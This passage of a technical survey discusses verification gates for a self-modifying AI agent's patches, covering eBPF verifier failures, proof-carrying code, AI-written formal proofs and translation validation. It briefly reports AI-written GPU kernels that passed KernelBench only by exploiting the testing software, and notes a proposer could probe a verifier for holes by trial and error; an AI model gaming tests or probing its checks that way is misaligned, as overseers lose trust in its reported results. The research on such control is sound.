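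A rejection can also do immediate damage. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe an incident in which the verifier rejected Cilium's valid networking programs after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost its network connections. They trace such rejections to the way the verifier handles branches that can never run. Suppose a register always holds 15, but its recorded range is 0 to 15, and the program tests whether it is at most 10, which is always false. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it followed the impossible branch and narrowed the range to 0 to 10. It then raised the lower limit to 15 to match the register's known bits, which gave an impossible range of 15 to 10. The verifier then reset the register to "any value" and continued, when it should have ruled the branch out. It could then reject the program over an apparent error in code that never runs.

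The refusal in the Cilium incident did harm because no older version was still running. After a restart, the kernel has to load its eBPF programs again, and the verifier checks them again. The result can also change when the kernel is upgraded. *In search of a stable BPF verifier* (Alden, 2025) reports that new kernels sometimes break existing eBPF programs. A self-modifying agent could face the same problem if its designers upgraded the verifier and the new one returned "unknown" for the version of the agent already in use. The designers could let the agent rely on the earlier proof, unless the upgrade fixed unsoundness in the old verifier.

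### Measured missed-safe rates

Neither Jia and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues counted the safe programs that the verifier accepts, so a missed-safe rate cannot be calculated from their data. Wu and colleagues report one for a small set of 31 safe programs. They compared the Linux verifier with PREVAIL, an alternative verifier that joins paths and so can handle loops of variable length, and with their own system, VEP.

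| Safe programs | Accepted by Linux verifier | Accepted by PREVAIL | Accepted by VEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Linux samples | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 PREVAIL samples | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 string functions | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 program that assigns requests to servers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total: 31 | 18 | 19 | 31 |

The missed-safe rate was 42 percent for the Linux verifier and 39 percent for PREVAIL. All three systems refused all ten unsafe programs in a separate group. PREVAIL did better on the two groups of samples but worse on the string functions. Wu and colleagues explain that PREVAIL's analysis can become imprecise when the end of a loop depends on data the program reads as it runs.

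VEP accepted every safe program, but only with annotations that the programmer has to add to the source code, such as what a function assumes about its inputs or what stays true on every round of a loop. These 31 programs needed 254 lines of annotations for 1,254 lines of code. An automated proposer might write such annotations with little effort. The rates come from a few programs that VEP's designers selected, and the large differences between groups show how strongly the result depends on the selection.

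A larger trial tested how many refusals a more precise method could reverse. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed that the kernel request a proof from an outside program whenever the verifier gets stuck. With this addition, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously refused, or 79 percent. The 512 came from 1,588 compiled files, many of which were the same source code compiled with different settings. Sun explained in a later message that he had removed files that the verifier analyzed in the same way. Because the collection contains only refused programs, the result measures how many refusals could be reversed, not how often the verifier refuses a safe program.

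### Unsafe programs that the verifier accepts

The verifier has also accepted programs that it should have refused. *SafeBPF* (Lim and Han, 2024) counts 41 published eBPF vulnerabilities from 2010 to 2023, 28 of which concerned memory safety. One of them, from 2021, arose because the verifier tracked the bounds of 32-bit arithmetic incorrectly, which let an ordinary user read and write any kernel memory and so take control of the machine.

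The verifier has grown as eBPF has gained features, from 5,245 lines of code in March 2019 to 15,274 in May 2024. According to Alden, the developer Daniel Xu counted changes to the verifier's main source file between kernel versions 6.3 and 6.13 and found that at least 73 of those that touched no other file were bug fixes. The count does not distinguish bugs that let unsafe programs through from bugs that blocked safe ones.

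Because of such vulnerabilities, most Linux distributions no longer let ordinary users load eBPF programs. Jia and colleagues say the aim is now to keep programming errors from crashing the kernel, not to stop malicious attacks. The verifier's long record is therefore mostly evidence about programs from people who want them to be safe. It gives much less support to a gate whose proposer submits thousands of candidates and might find a hole in the verifier by trial and error.

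A sound verifier would not have prevented every failure. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) examined vulnerabilities from the kernel's repair history, automated tests and public databases, and found more in the runtime than in the verifier. The runtime, which had the largest share, is the kernel code that eBPF programs call and share data with. It belongs to the trusted base because the verifier's guarantees depend on it working correctly.

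Other bugs lie outside the specification. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to translate eBPF programs into Rust. In 115 programs, the system found and fixed 137 places where the program called a kernel function without checking whether the call had succeeded. It also found nine bugs in real projects whose programs the verifier accepts, and the developers have acknowledged and fixed eight of them. In one kind of bug, a program copies text into a buffer, and the verifier can check that the copy fits but not that the text ends where it should.

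### Precision and a small trusted base

A domain that could relate the lengths of the two records in the 800-byte buffer would let the verifier accept that program. But Cai and colleagues consider such domains impractical inside the kernel because they run slowly and need a lot of code. That code would also become part of the trusted base.

One response is to prove each addition correct before installing it. Shachnai and colleagues did this for multiplication, where the old transfer function discarded all its information when an input might be negative. They wrote a more precise function and used an automatic solver to compare the two, and the kernel's developers adopted the new one. However, Gbadamosi and colleagues note that nobody has formally verified the whole verifier. Proofs about its parts can also leave gaps. Other researchers had proved the verifier's handling of branches sound,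 but only for branches that can run, so their proofs did not reveal the problem with impossible branches.

Jia and colleagues propose doing without the verifier. In their system, Rex, programmers write kernel programs in a restricted form of Rust, whose compiler rejects most memory errors. Run-time checks cover what the compiler cannot establish, and a timer stops any program that runs too long. This avoids refusals caused by the verifier's limits, and Jia and colleagues measured no loss of speed. But the kernel's safety then depends on the correctness of Rust's compiler and libraries, which Lim and Han estimate at about 1.6 million lines of code.

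Lim and Han keep the verifier and add a second barrier that confines each eBPF program to its own area of memory while it runs, so that a mistake in the verifier's bounds does not expose the rest of the kernel. The overhead was at most 4 percent in their tests of whole applications. A self-modifying agent could run inside a similar barrier, which would limit the harm from a wrong "proved" verdict only where that harm involves access to something outside the barrier.

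Sun's proposal gains precision while requiring trust in much less code. The solver that searches for proofs has more than 500,000 lines, but it runs outside the kernel. The kernel has to trust only a proof checker of about 5,000 lines, although Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. The proof for the program with the 800-byte buffer has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

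## Proof-carrying code and machine-written proofs

Sun's proposal for eBPF revives proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it is safe. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced the idea in 1996 to address the same problem, running untrusted code inside an operating system's kernel. Their examples were packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages to pass on. Necula gave a more general account in 1997.

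### From code to condition to proof

The receiving side publishes a *safety policy* that states what a program may assume when it starts, what must hold before each dangerous instruction, and which rules of inference a proof may use. As before, the line-viewing tool's requests may be any integers, and every read must stay inside the buffer. The rules of inference are those of ordinary arithmetic.

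A program called a verification-condition generator turns the code into a formula, the *verification condition*. If the formula is true, no run of the program can break the policy. Variant C of the bounds check, which interval analysis could not prove safe, makes a good example:

```
if i < 0:   i = 0
if i > 99:  i = 99
if k < 0:   k = 0
# claim: 0 <= i <= 99 and k >= 0
if k > 99 - i:  k = 99 - i
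last = i + k
read buf[last]
```

The proposer has added the claim in the middle to make the proof easier. The generator splits the program there and works backwards through the second half:

1. Just before the read, the policy requires 0 ≤ `last` ≤ 99.
2. The previous line sets `last` to `i + k`, so before that line the requirement is 0 ≤ *i* + *k* ≤ 99.
3. The `if` line replaces `k` with `99 - i` when `k` is larger than that. Before this line, the requirement therefore has two cases. If *k* > 99 − *i*, then 0 ≤ *i* + (99 − *i*) ≤ 99 must hold. If *k* ≤ 99 − *i*, then 0 ≤ *i* + *k* ≤ 99 must hold.

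The verification condition for the first half is that the three opening lines make the claim true for any request. The condition for the second half is that both cases hold for all integers *i* and *k* with 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 99 and *k* ≥ 0.

The proof of the second half has two cases. In the first, the sum is exactly 99. In the second, *i* and *k* are both at least 0, so their sum is too, and adding *i* to both sides of *k* ≤ 99 − *i* gives *i* + *k* ≤ 99. A formal version gives a rule for each step, such as "from *a* ≤ *b*, infer *a* + *c* ≤ *b* + *c*", and the statements the rule applies to. The checker confirms that every step follows its rule and that the last line is the verification condition.

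The gate computes the verification condition itself from the code it receives, so it can check the proof without information about who wrote it or whether anyone altered the package in transit. It rejects an altered program unless the old proof still matches the condition computed from the altered code, in which case the program also obeys the policy.

A loop needs its own claim, called a loop invariant, which must hold at the start of every round. Interval analysis found no upper limit for the counter *n* in the loop that counted button presses, but a proposer can attach the invariant 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *i* ≤ 100. It holds at the beginning, when both variables are 0. A round runs only if *i* is below 100, and it adds 1 to *i* and at most 1 to *n*, so the invariant still holds afterwards. Finding an invariant can take ingenuity, but checking this one takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

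### Moving the work to the proposer

With proof-carrying code, the proposer of a patch, rather than a static analyzer, has to find out why the patch is safe. An "unknown" verdict then means that the proposer found no proof, so designers can lower the unknown rate by improving the proposer's search for proofs, without changing the gate or enlarging the trusted base.

A missing or invalid proof does not establish a fault, so the gate no longer has a natural way to reach the verdict "shown unsafe". It would need a counterexample from the proposer or a separate tool. For variant B, the request `i = 0` and `k = 0` is a counterexample because it leads to a read at position 100.

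In the original design, the trusted base includes the verification-condition generator and the safety policy as well as the proof checker. The generator has to model every machine instruction correctly, and the policy often includes special rules about types of data. A mistake in the generator or these rules could let an unsafe program through with a valid proof. To address this, Andrew Appel and colleagues developed *foundational proof-carrying code* from 2000 onwards. They define in logic how each instruction changes the machine and what counts as a safe run, and the proposer proves safety directly from those definitions. The proposer may still use a generator or a type system to find the proof, but must then prove that its rules are correct. This leaves the checker, its logic, the definition of the machine and the policy in the trusted base, but makes the proofs longer.

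A proof about source code also leaves the compiler in the trusted base. Chlipala's essay *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* contrasts two remedies. A *certified* compiler, such as CompCert, comes with one proof that covers everything it compiles. A *certifying* compiler translates the proof along with the program, producing a new proof about the machine code each time. Early certifying compilers did this for types. They output typed assembly language, whose memory safety a simple program could check.

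A certifying compiler suits an agent that rewrites its own tools, because the agent can change the compiler without anyone having to prove it correct again, as a certified compiler would require. If the changed compiler translates a program incorrectly, it will fail to produce a valid proof, and the gate will reject the result.

Another option is to ignore the compiler and prove the finished machine code safe. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked proof about the whole run of a Linux program, including the standard C library, and gives the smaller trusted base as one reason for working at this level. A proof about a program can still leave out the software the program relies on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with many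 generated inputs exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the program's supporting code.

### The falling cost of proofs

Most early work on proof-carrying code dealt with memory safety, where a compiler could generate most of the proof. Proving stronger properties required experts. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, whose verification took about 20 person-years. The team specified the kernel's behavior and proved that the C code follows the specification, which is a much stronger result than proving that the kernel doesn't crash.

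In mid-2025, language models could seldom prove that code met its specification. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes results for VERINA, a benchmark of 189 Lean programming tasks with formal specifications. With one attempt at each task, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4 percent but produced a successful proof for only 3.6 percent.

By May 2026 such tests had become easy. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 423 formal specifications in Lean and had it write a program for each one and prove that the program met the specification. The model worked in a loop, with a tool for searching Lean's mathematical library, and solved 95.0 percent of the set with up to 50 model calls per specification. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so this figure measures only programming and proving.

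The benchmark CLEVER also tests whether a model can write the specification. Each of its 161 tasks gives an English description of a small function. The model writes a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It then writes the function and proves that the function meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed one task. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and the best completed 59.

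The main obstacle was the benchmark itself. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's designers reviewed and accepted all of these findings. The best agent succeeded on 96.2 percent of the tasks whose premises were sound. Newer models have appeared since, but neither test leaves much room to measure their progress. Both also consist mainly of short, self-contained problems, so the scores do not measure how often a model could prove a patch to a large program correct.

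Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project from that autumn in which Anthropic and the company Theorem worked on 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcomes of these tests into theorems about compiled code, and Claude proved them for 239 test programs. Each theorem states that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB.

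EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems concern a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, and that each program has one thread, uses a fixed amount of memory and loads no libraries while running. The work took a few weeks, and Rocq checked the results. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs came to about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction.

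The figure of 239 programs counts only successes. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and Claude patched bugs in some of the code, so the figure can't be used to calculate an unknown rate or a missed-safe rate. The property is far weaker than the one proved for seL4. A decompression library that turned every file into nonsense would satisfy it, unless the test contained an assertion about the output. OpenNET mentions one stronger result from the same project, a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to the published standard for the format.

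*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the other project, in which Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the reference library for Signal, an encrypted messaging protocol, at the level of machine code. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. They produced about 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor definitions. A human reviewer has to read only the trusted lines, about one for every 250 lines of proof. The proofs cover a small program built around the library for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to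 Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

In both projects the theorems start from a definition of the processor, and a small kernel checks the proofs, much as in foundational proof-carrying code. Other AI-written proofs are about a model of the program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents copy 4,071 functions, about 16 percent of the standard Python interpreter and its libraries, into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. Each copy first had to agree with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. A gate that used these proofs would also rely on the copies matching the compiled code on all other inputs.

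A few weeks of work by AI agents can't be compared directly with 20 person-years of work by experts, because the first is elapsed time, the second is labor, and the properties proved differ. Theorem's *lf-lean* (2026) offers a comparison in matching units. AI models translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean, with proofs that the translation was correct. Theorem puts the human effort at about 2 person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. The ratio of 350 depends on that estimate, since nobody did the translation by hand. A program derived the specification from the original text, so nobody had to write it.

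### When the proposer finds no proof

A proposer may fail to find a proof because the code is wrong, because the specification is wrong, because the budget ran out, or because the logic contains no proof. Sosso and colleagues recorded which of these reasons their agents gave. The table shows the results when Claude, with only basic instructions, tried to prove its own 161 specifications equivalent to CLEVER's.

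| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Equivalence proved | 59 |
| Reference specification faulty | 66 |
| Two different but defensible readings of the description | 22 |
| Claude's specification faulty | 9 |
| Both specifications faulty | 1 |
| Time ran out | 4 |

Claude attributed 98 of the 102 failures to real differences between the two specifications and 4 to searches that were too short. The agents had to support such diagnoses with arguments or counterexamples. The proportions would be different for patches to an agent, where the gate's specification stays fixed and the proposer can keep revising the code.

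The budget mattered more in Yao's experiments, where the success rate rose with the number of model calls. Some specifications that looked too hard after ten calls were solved with more. On the hardest ones, a single agent that kept working did better than a search that split the budget among several agents.

Sometimes a failed proof does reveal bad code. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes an account of DeepMind's researchers running their system on older versions of Signal with known flaws, where it identified the flaws and showed that it could not verify those versions. According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of bugs in the 123-library project that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. Andrews and Zhang's attempt to prove theorems about Python led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them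 for faults that ordinary Python code could use to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

The failure alone rarely shows which of these cases applies, but the tools can help. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that write security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. When SPARK's prover cannot establish a condition, it returns a precise error message, often with a counterexample. A gate could run the patch on the counterexample in isolation and return "shown unsafe" if the patch misbehaved. If the patch behaved correctly, the proposer would know that the proof needed work and that the code might be fine.

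When a proof attempt fails without producing a counterexample, the chance that the patch is safe depends on how often the proposer's patches are safe. Suppose the proposer can prove 90 percent of its safe patches. If 800 of 1,000 patches are safe, 80 safe and 200 unsafe patches remain unproved, so 29 percent of the unproved patches are safe. If 990 are safe, 99 safe and 10 unsafe patches remain unproved, so 91 percent of the unproved patches are safe. A failure is stronger evidence that a patch is unsafe when the proposer can prove more of its safe patches. With 800 safe patches and a proof rate of 99 percent, only 4 percent of the unproved patches are safe.

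### Agents that exchange code

So far, the agent has proposed its own modifications. In an essay, Chlipala proposes that agents also take code from one another, as bacteria do with genes. An agent that found a better way to do something could share a module, and the recipient could install it at once instead of learning the skill.

The recipient would need a reason to trust the module. A digital signature confirms who sent it, but the sender may be malicious, hacked, or honestly mistaken. Chlipala cites the event-stream incident, in which a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package and added a vulnerability that activated only in certain circumstances involving bitcoin. With proof-carrying code, the recipient doesn't need to trust the sender. Agents could even buy improvements from competitors, and Chlipala imagines a global market in them.

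A recipient could instead run the module in a sandbox, which limits its access to the rest of the system. Chlipala gives several reasons to prefer proofs. A proved module needs no monitoring while it runs, which can reduce run-time overhead. A sandbox cannot establish that the module computes the right answer, and usually cannot stop it from leaking secrets through side channels. Like other run-time checks, a sandbox can often respond to misbehavior only by halting the program.

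A proof's value to the recipient depends on the property proved. An isolation property, such as memory safety, keeps a module from interfering with other parts of the agent, and a type system can prove much of it automatically. Functional correctness specifies exactly what the module must compute and usually takes the most work to prove. A recipient who had only an isolation proof would still need a benchmark to find out whether the module was any better.

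### What a specification can express

Chlipala concedes that choosing the right specification is still hard. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that doing so is infeasible for the AI dangers people fear most. A formal proof establishes a statement about symbols, so a conclusion about the physical world also requires an accurate model of the relevant part of the world and data about its current state. For example, no one can compute from an arbitrary DNA sequence whether the resulting organism would harm people, so no one can prove that a machine that makes DNA to order will never produce a harmful sequence. On this view, making proofs easier to produce does not help, because scientists do not yet know enough to model these dangers.

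In the same year, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out an approach called *guaranteed safe AI*, in which a system has an explicit world model, a safety specification stated in terms of that model, and a verifier that relates the two. Advocates of this approach accept that a guarantee is only as good as the world model, but they argue that the model need not be exact. It can be deliberately pessimistic or include several rival hypotheses, and the verifier can prove an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Designers can also begin with narrow tasks, such as controlling a piece of equipment, for which good models exist.

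The 2026 proofs do not settle this dispute. They show that verification now takes much less work, but they model only processors, operating systems and, for Signal, an attacker's access to messages and keys. Dickson's objection concerns biology and human behavior, which these proofs did not need to model.

A gate on self-modification can avoid much of the problem if its specification covers only the computer. The rule "The patched agent never writes outside its working directory" requires a model of the file system but not of society. Such a rule can contain an agent's code, but it does not limit the harm the agent could do with permitted actions, such as sending a persuasive but false message.

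Even specifications that cover only software are often wrong. CLEVER's faulty references described small functions, and people had written them carefully for a benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found that these references tended to require too little, for instance by leaving open what a function should do with unusual inputs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions.

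Some checks on a specification can be automated. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes whether a verifier accepts a proof from whether the proof concerns the intended specification and whether that specification captures what people want. For programs in the verification language Dafny, it proposes a gate that rejects any proof whose stated result mentions no definition from the specification. This catches proofs of irrelevant statements, but a proof about a definition that is true of every input would still pass.

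Designers can also test a specification against existing software. OpenNET reports that, as part of the 123-library project, AI produced an interpreter for a subset of Python and a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. Python has no precise written definition, as Andrews and Zhang note, so the description itself needed checking. The interpreter and standard Python ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs and gave matching results on 99.95 percent of them. The remaining differences were known edge cases.

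## Checking each rewrite against its predecessor

Translation validation compares each piece of translated code with the code it came from. It needs no written specification, because the old code serves as one. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed it for compilers in 1998, and George Necula applied it to an optimizing compiler in 2000.

The validator examines only the two programs, so it does not matter what produced the rewrite. This suits rewrites by language models, because nobody can prove in advance that a language model will rewrite code correctly.

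### Refinement

Most validators check that a new program *refines* the old one, meaning that on every input it does only what the old program was allowed to do. They do not require identical behavior, because languages like C leave some operations undefined, such as reading outside an array, and compilers may assume that programs never perform them.

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, give the exact rule for LLVM, a set of compiler components that translates many languages through a common intermediate code. The rule has three cases:

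- If the old code does something immediately undefined, such as dividing by zero, the new code may do anything.
- If the old code returns *poison*, a marker for a meaningless result, the new code may return any value but must not do anything immediately undefined. An addition that overflows after the compiler was promised it would not is one source of poison.
- If the old code returns an ordinary value, the new code must return the same value.

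Refinement can hold in only one direction. Variants A and C of the bounds check compute the same position unless `i + k` overflows a 32-bit integer, in which case A reads outside the buffer and C does not. A gate may approve replacing A with C, because the two differ only where A's behavior is undefined, but it must not approve the reverse, which would introduce the out-of-bounds read.

To check the replacement of C with A, a validator uses an automatic solver to search for 32-bit values of `i` and `k`, with `i` between 0 and 99 and `k` at least 0, for which the two variants compute different positions. One such pair is `i = 1` and `k = 2147483647`. No such pair would exist if integers had unlimited size, so the rewrite fails only on overflow.

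### Relating two loops

A loop can run any number of times, so a single comparison of this kind is not enough. Suppose an agent speeds up a loop by replacing a multiplication with an addition:

```
OLD                       NEW
i = 0                     i = 0
s = 0                     s = 0
                          t = 0
while i < n:              while i < n:
    s = s + 4 * i             s = s + t
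    i = i + 1                 t = t + 4
                              i = i + 1
```

To prove that both versions compute the same `s` for every `n`, the validator needs a *simulation relation*, a statement that links the variables of the two programs at the start of each round. Here the relation is that `i` and `s` have the same values in both programs and *t* = 4*i*. It holds at the beginning, when all the variables are 0.

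The validator then uses the solver to search for a state in which the relation holds but fails after both loops run one more round. No such state exists, because the old program adds 4*i* to `s` and the new one adds `t`, which is the same number, and `t` then becomes 4*i* + 4, or 4(*i* + 1), as the relation requires for the next round. The relation therefore holds after any number of rounds. Both loops stop at the same `i`, so they end with the same `s`.

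Suppose the new version keeps `t` in a single byte, which holds 0 to 255 and then wraps to 0. The solver finds a state with `i = 63` and `t = 252`, after which `t` becomes 0 instead of 256. This version is correct for every `n` up to 64 but wrong at `n = 65`.

A state found this way does not always prove that the rewrite is wrong, because the program may never reach it. The validator can run both versions on a suspect input, here `n = 65`. If the results differ, the verdict is "shown unsafe". If they agree, the verdict remains "unknown", and the validator may need a better simulation relation.

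### Alive2 and bounded checks

Alive2, a leading validator for LLVM, unrolls each loop into a fixed number of copies of its body and has a solver compare the results. It doesn't use simulation relations. LLVM's developers use it to check proposed optimizations before accepting them.

A validator that unrolled the above loop 14 times would miss the single-byte version's error, which first appears in round 65. Finding no counterexample within that bound shows only that the two programs agree when the loop runs at most 14 times. A conservative gate would have to treat this result as "unknown" unless it could also prove that the loop never runs longer.

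Alive2 also checks one integer size at a time, so a proof for 32-bit integers does not cover 64-bit ones. This matters to compiler developers, who want rules that hold for every size, but it matters less for a gate, because a patch to an agent uses specific sizes.

Time is a more serious limit. Alive2 encodes both functions in full, and its solver breaks arithmetic down into operations on single bits, which makes multiplication and division slow to check. Unsigned integer division rounds down, so `(x / y) * y <= x` always holds and a compiler may replace the comparison with "true". Liao and colleagues ran Alive2 on the 32-bit version for two hours, and it did not finish the proof.

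In one test, Alive2 proved 20 of 30 valid rewrites without loops and ran out of time on the other 10, a missed-safe rate of 33 percent. But half of the rewrites had been chosen because Alive2 could not settle them within its usual ten seconds. It proved each of the other 15 in less than a second. It also refuted 29 of 30 invalid rewrites. Extra time seldom helps much, since Alive2's designers found that extending the limit from one minute to five produced less than 5 percent more results.

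Liao and colleagues built Trivet, which combines the language model GPT-5.5 with Lean. A conventional program writes the theorem and the routine parts of the proof, and the model fills the gaps. At the same time, the model looks for a counterexample, and Lean checks whichever result comes first. On 148 rewrites, Trivet proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Proofs took 11 minutes on average for loop-free rewrites and about 29 minutes for rewrites with loops. Refuting a loop-free rewrite took about a minute.

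Without the prepared parts of the proof, the model proved 47 of the 60 valid loop-free rewrites at an average cost of $13.23. Supplying those parts reduced the average cost for the same 47 to $1.47.

In the one undecided case, the rewrite replaced a loop that adds *x* to a total *n* times with the product *x* × *n*. This is wrong only when *x* is poison and *n* is 0. In that case, the loop never uses *x* and returns 0, but the product is poison. Trivet stopped after five attempts to find a counterexample, and a conservative gate would have correctly refused the rewrite.

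Trivet's unknown rate was below 1 percent and its missed-safe rate was zero, but only on a narrow class of code. Trivet handles integer instructions but not memory or floating-point numbers, and the only loops it accepts are simple ones that the rewrite removes.

### From C to Rust

Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) tested larger rewrites in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*. A language model translated 519 C programs into Rust, and their system, R2C2, tried to prove that each translation refines the original. The programs averaged 13 lines, and the longest had 154. R2C2 compiles both versions to LLVM's intermediate code so that they can be compared. An AI agent then writes the proof, and Rocq checks it. Kim and colleagues also ran two earlier tools, VERT and RustAssure, on the same translations.

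| Tool | Proved or validated | Difference reported | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

R2C2 left 1.3 percent of the translations undecided, VERT 44 percent and RustAssure 57 percent. The first column also reflects a different standard for each tool. R2C2's proofs cover every permitted input and any number of loop iterations. VERT validates a translation if it finds no difference in two minutes of random testing and two minutes of bounded checking, which unrolls loops up to 14 times. RustAssure explores some of the program's paths within a time limit. A conservative gate could therefore accept only R2C2's 486 proven translations.

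Most of the reported differences were mistaken. VERT produced counterexamples for 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct, and none of the counterexamples was genuine. In 65 cases, VERT supplied invalid inputs, such as an array with the wrong length.

Only three of R2C2's own 26 counterexamples were genuine. Another 20 came from signed overflow, which C leaves undefined. The compiler had given the overflow a definite result in the intermediate code, so R2C2 required the Rust version to reproduce a result that C does not guarantee. The remaining three arose similarly, from reads beyond the end of a table row.

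R2C2's unknown rate therefore understates how many safe rewrites a gate would block. If the 23 translations with false counterexamples are otherwise correct, the missed-safe rate is between 4.5 and 5.8 percent, depending on how many of the seven failures are also correct. Most of these misses come from mistaken "shown unsafe" verdicts. The rates could be higher on unfamiliar code, because Kim and colleagues modeled the library functions and data types that appear in this benchmark. The seven failures all involved features R2C2 does not support, such as data structures that contain others of the same type.

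One genuine counterexample was an overflow that ordinary tests would rarely reveal. The C program stores the length of a text in a 32-bit number, so it stores the length of a text of 2³² + 3 characters as 3 and processes only the first three characters. The Rust version also computes the length as 3, but it goes through the whole text and crashes.

A validation took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. The median was 13 minutes and $1.09, and the most expensive case, with three nested loops, took more than five and a half hours and cost $44. Kim and colleagues also validated a translation of a 312-line image library. Validating the function that reads images took 12.6 hours, and validating the one that writes them took 7 hours. An agent that rewrote itself many times a day could run such proofs for small functions but would have to wait for the larger ones.

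In R2C2, an agent also decides which arguments of the two programs correspond. That choice is part of the theorem, so a wrong match could lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement. A gate on self-modification would have to set the matches itself or check the agent's choices separately.

### An AI system's own training code

Translation validation is well suited to code that trains and runs AI models, because a faster version is valuable even if it computes exactly the same thing. Much of the computing time goes into GPU kernels, which are short programs that thousands of threads execute at once on a graphics processor.

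Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel used in its Gemini models by 23 percent, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also made a kernel for FlashAttention, a fast method for one of the main steps in a language model, up to 32.5 percent faster, and removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the chips' designers confirmed that the circuit change was correct.

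Developers usually check AI-written kernels by running them on sample inputs and comparing the results with a reference program's. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) cites an audit of the benchmark KernelBench, in which some kernels passed the tests and appeared 50 to 120 times faster only because they exploited the testing software. Excluding the affected tasks reduced the average speedup from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

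Threads can introduce data races, which tests easily miss. If one thread writes to a memory cell while another reads it, the result can depend on which operation happens first. A kernel with a data race may pass every test and still fail on a different chip.

Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, built a checker called Volta that runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers. It obtains a formula for each output, reports any data race it meets on the way, and then checks whether the formulas are equal. One of their examples is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The direct formula and the one used in FlashAttention are:

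e^(*x*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*x*ⱼ)  and  e^(*x*ᵢ − *M*) / Σ e^(*x*ⱼ − *M*)

Here *M* is the largest number in the list. The second formula is the first with top and bottom multiplied by e^(−*M*), so the two are equal. FlashAttention computes its sum in stages and updates *M* as it goes, which makes the actual formulas much longer.

Z3, a widely used general solver, returned "unknown" for all three FlashAttention kernels that Driscoll and colleagues compared with a simple reference. When given the rule that e^*x* × e^*y* = e^(*x*+*y*), it still failed to reach an answer, and ran for about five minutes instead of three seconds. Volta's specialized procedure proved all three kernels equivalent to the reference in under three minutes each. It also proved equivalence for a convolution kernel that a language model had optimized over 13 rounds and for three matrix kernels written by Claude Code.

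Volta requires all data sizes to be fixed in advance. It also assumes that all thread blocks behave alike, so it checks only the first. That is reasonable for kernels from cooperative programmers, but a kernel that worked correctly only in the first block would pass. A gate would have to check every block or prove that they behave alike.

LARK, a system by Zhang, Nie and colleagues, compares a kernel with a reference program in PyTorch, a common library for AI software. It uses a Lean model of the graphics processor, and language models write the proofs. GLM 5.3 proved 10 of 12 basic kernels correct in two of the three languages tested and 9 in the third, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five of a harder set. Two smaller models proved only 3 of the 12. In each language every model attempted the same kernels, and every failure was a proof that ran out of attempts or budget, so the share of unknown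 verdicts depended heavily on which model wrote the proofs. LARK also rejected all 42 kernels that the researchers had deliberately made faulty.

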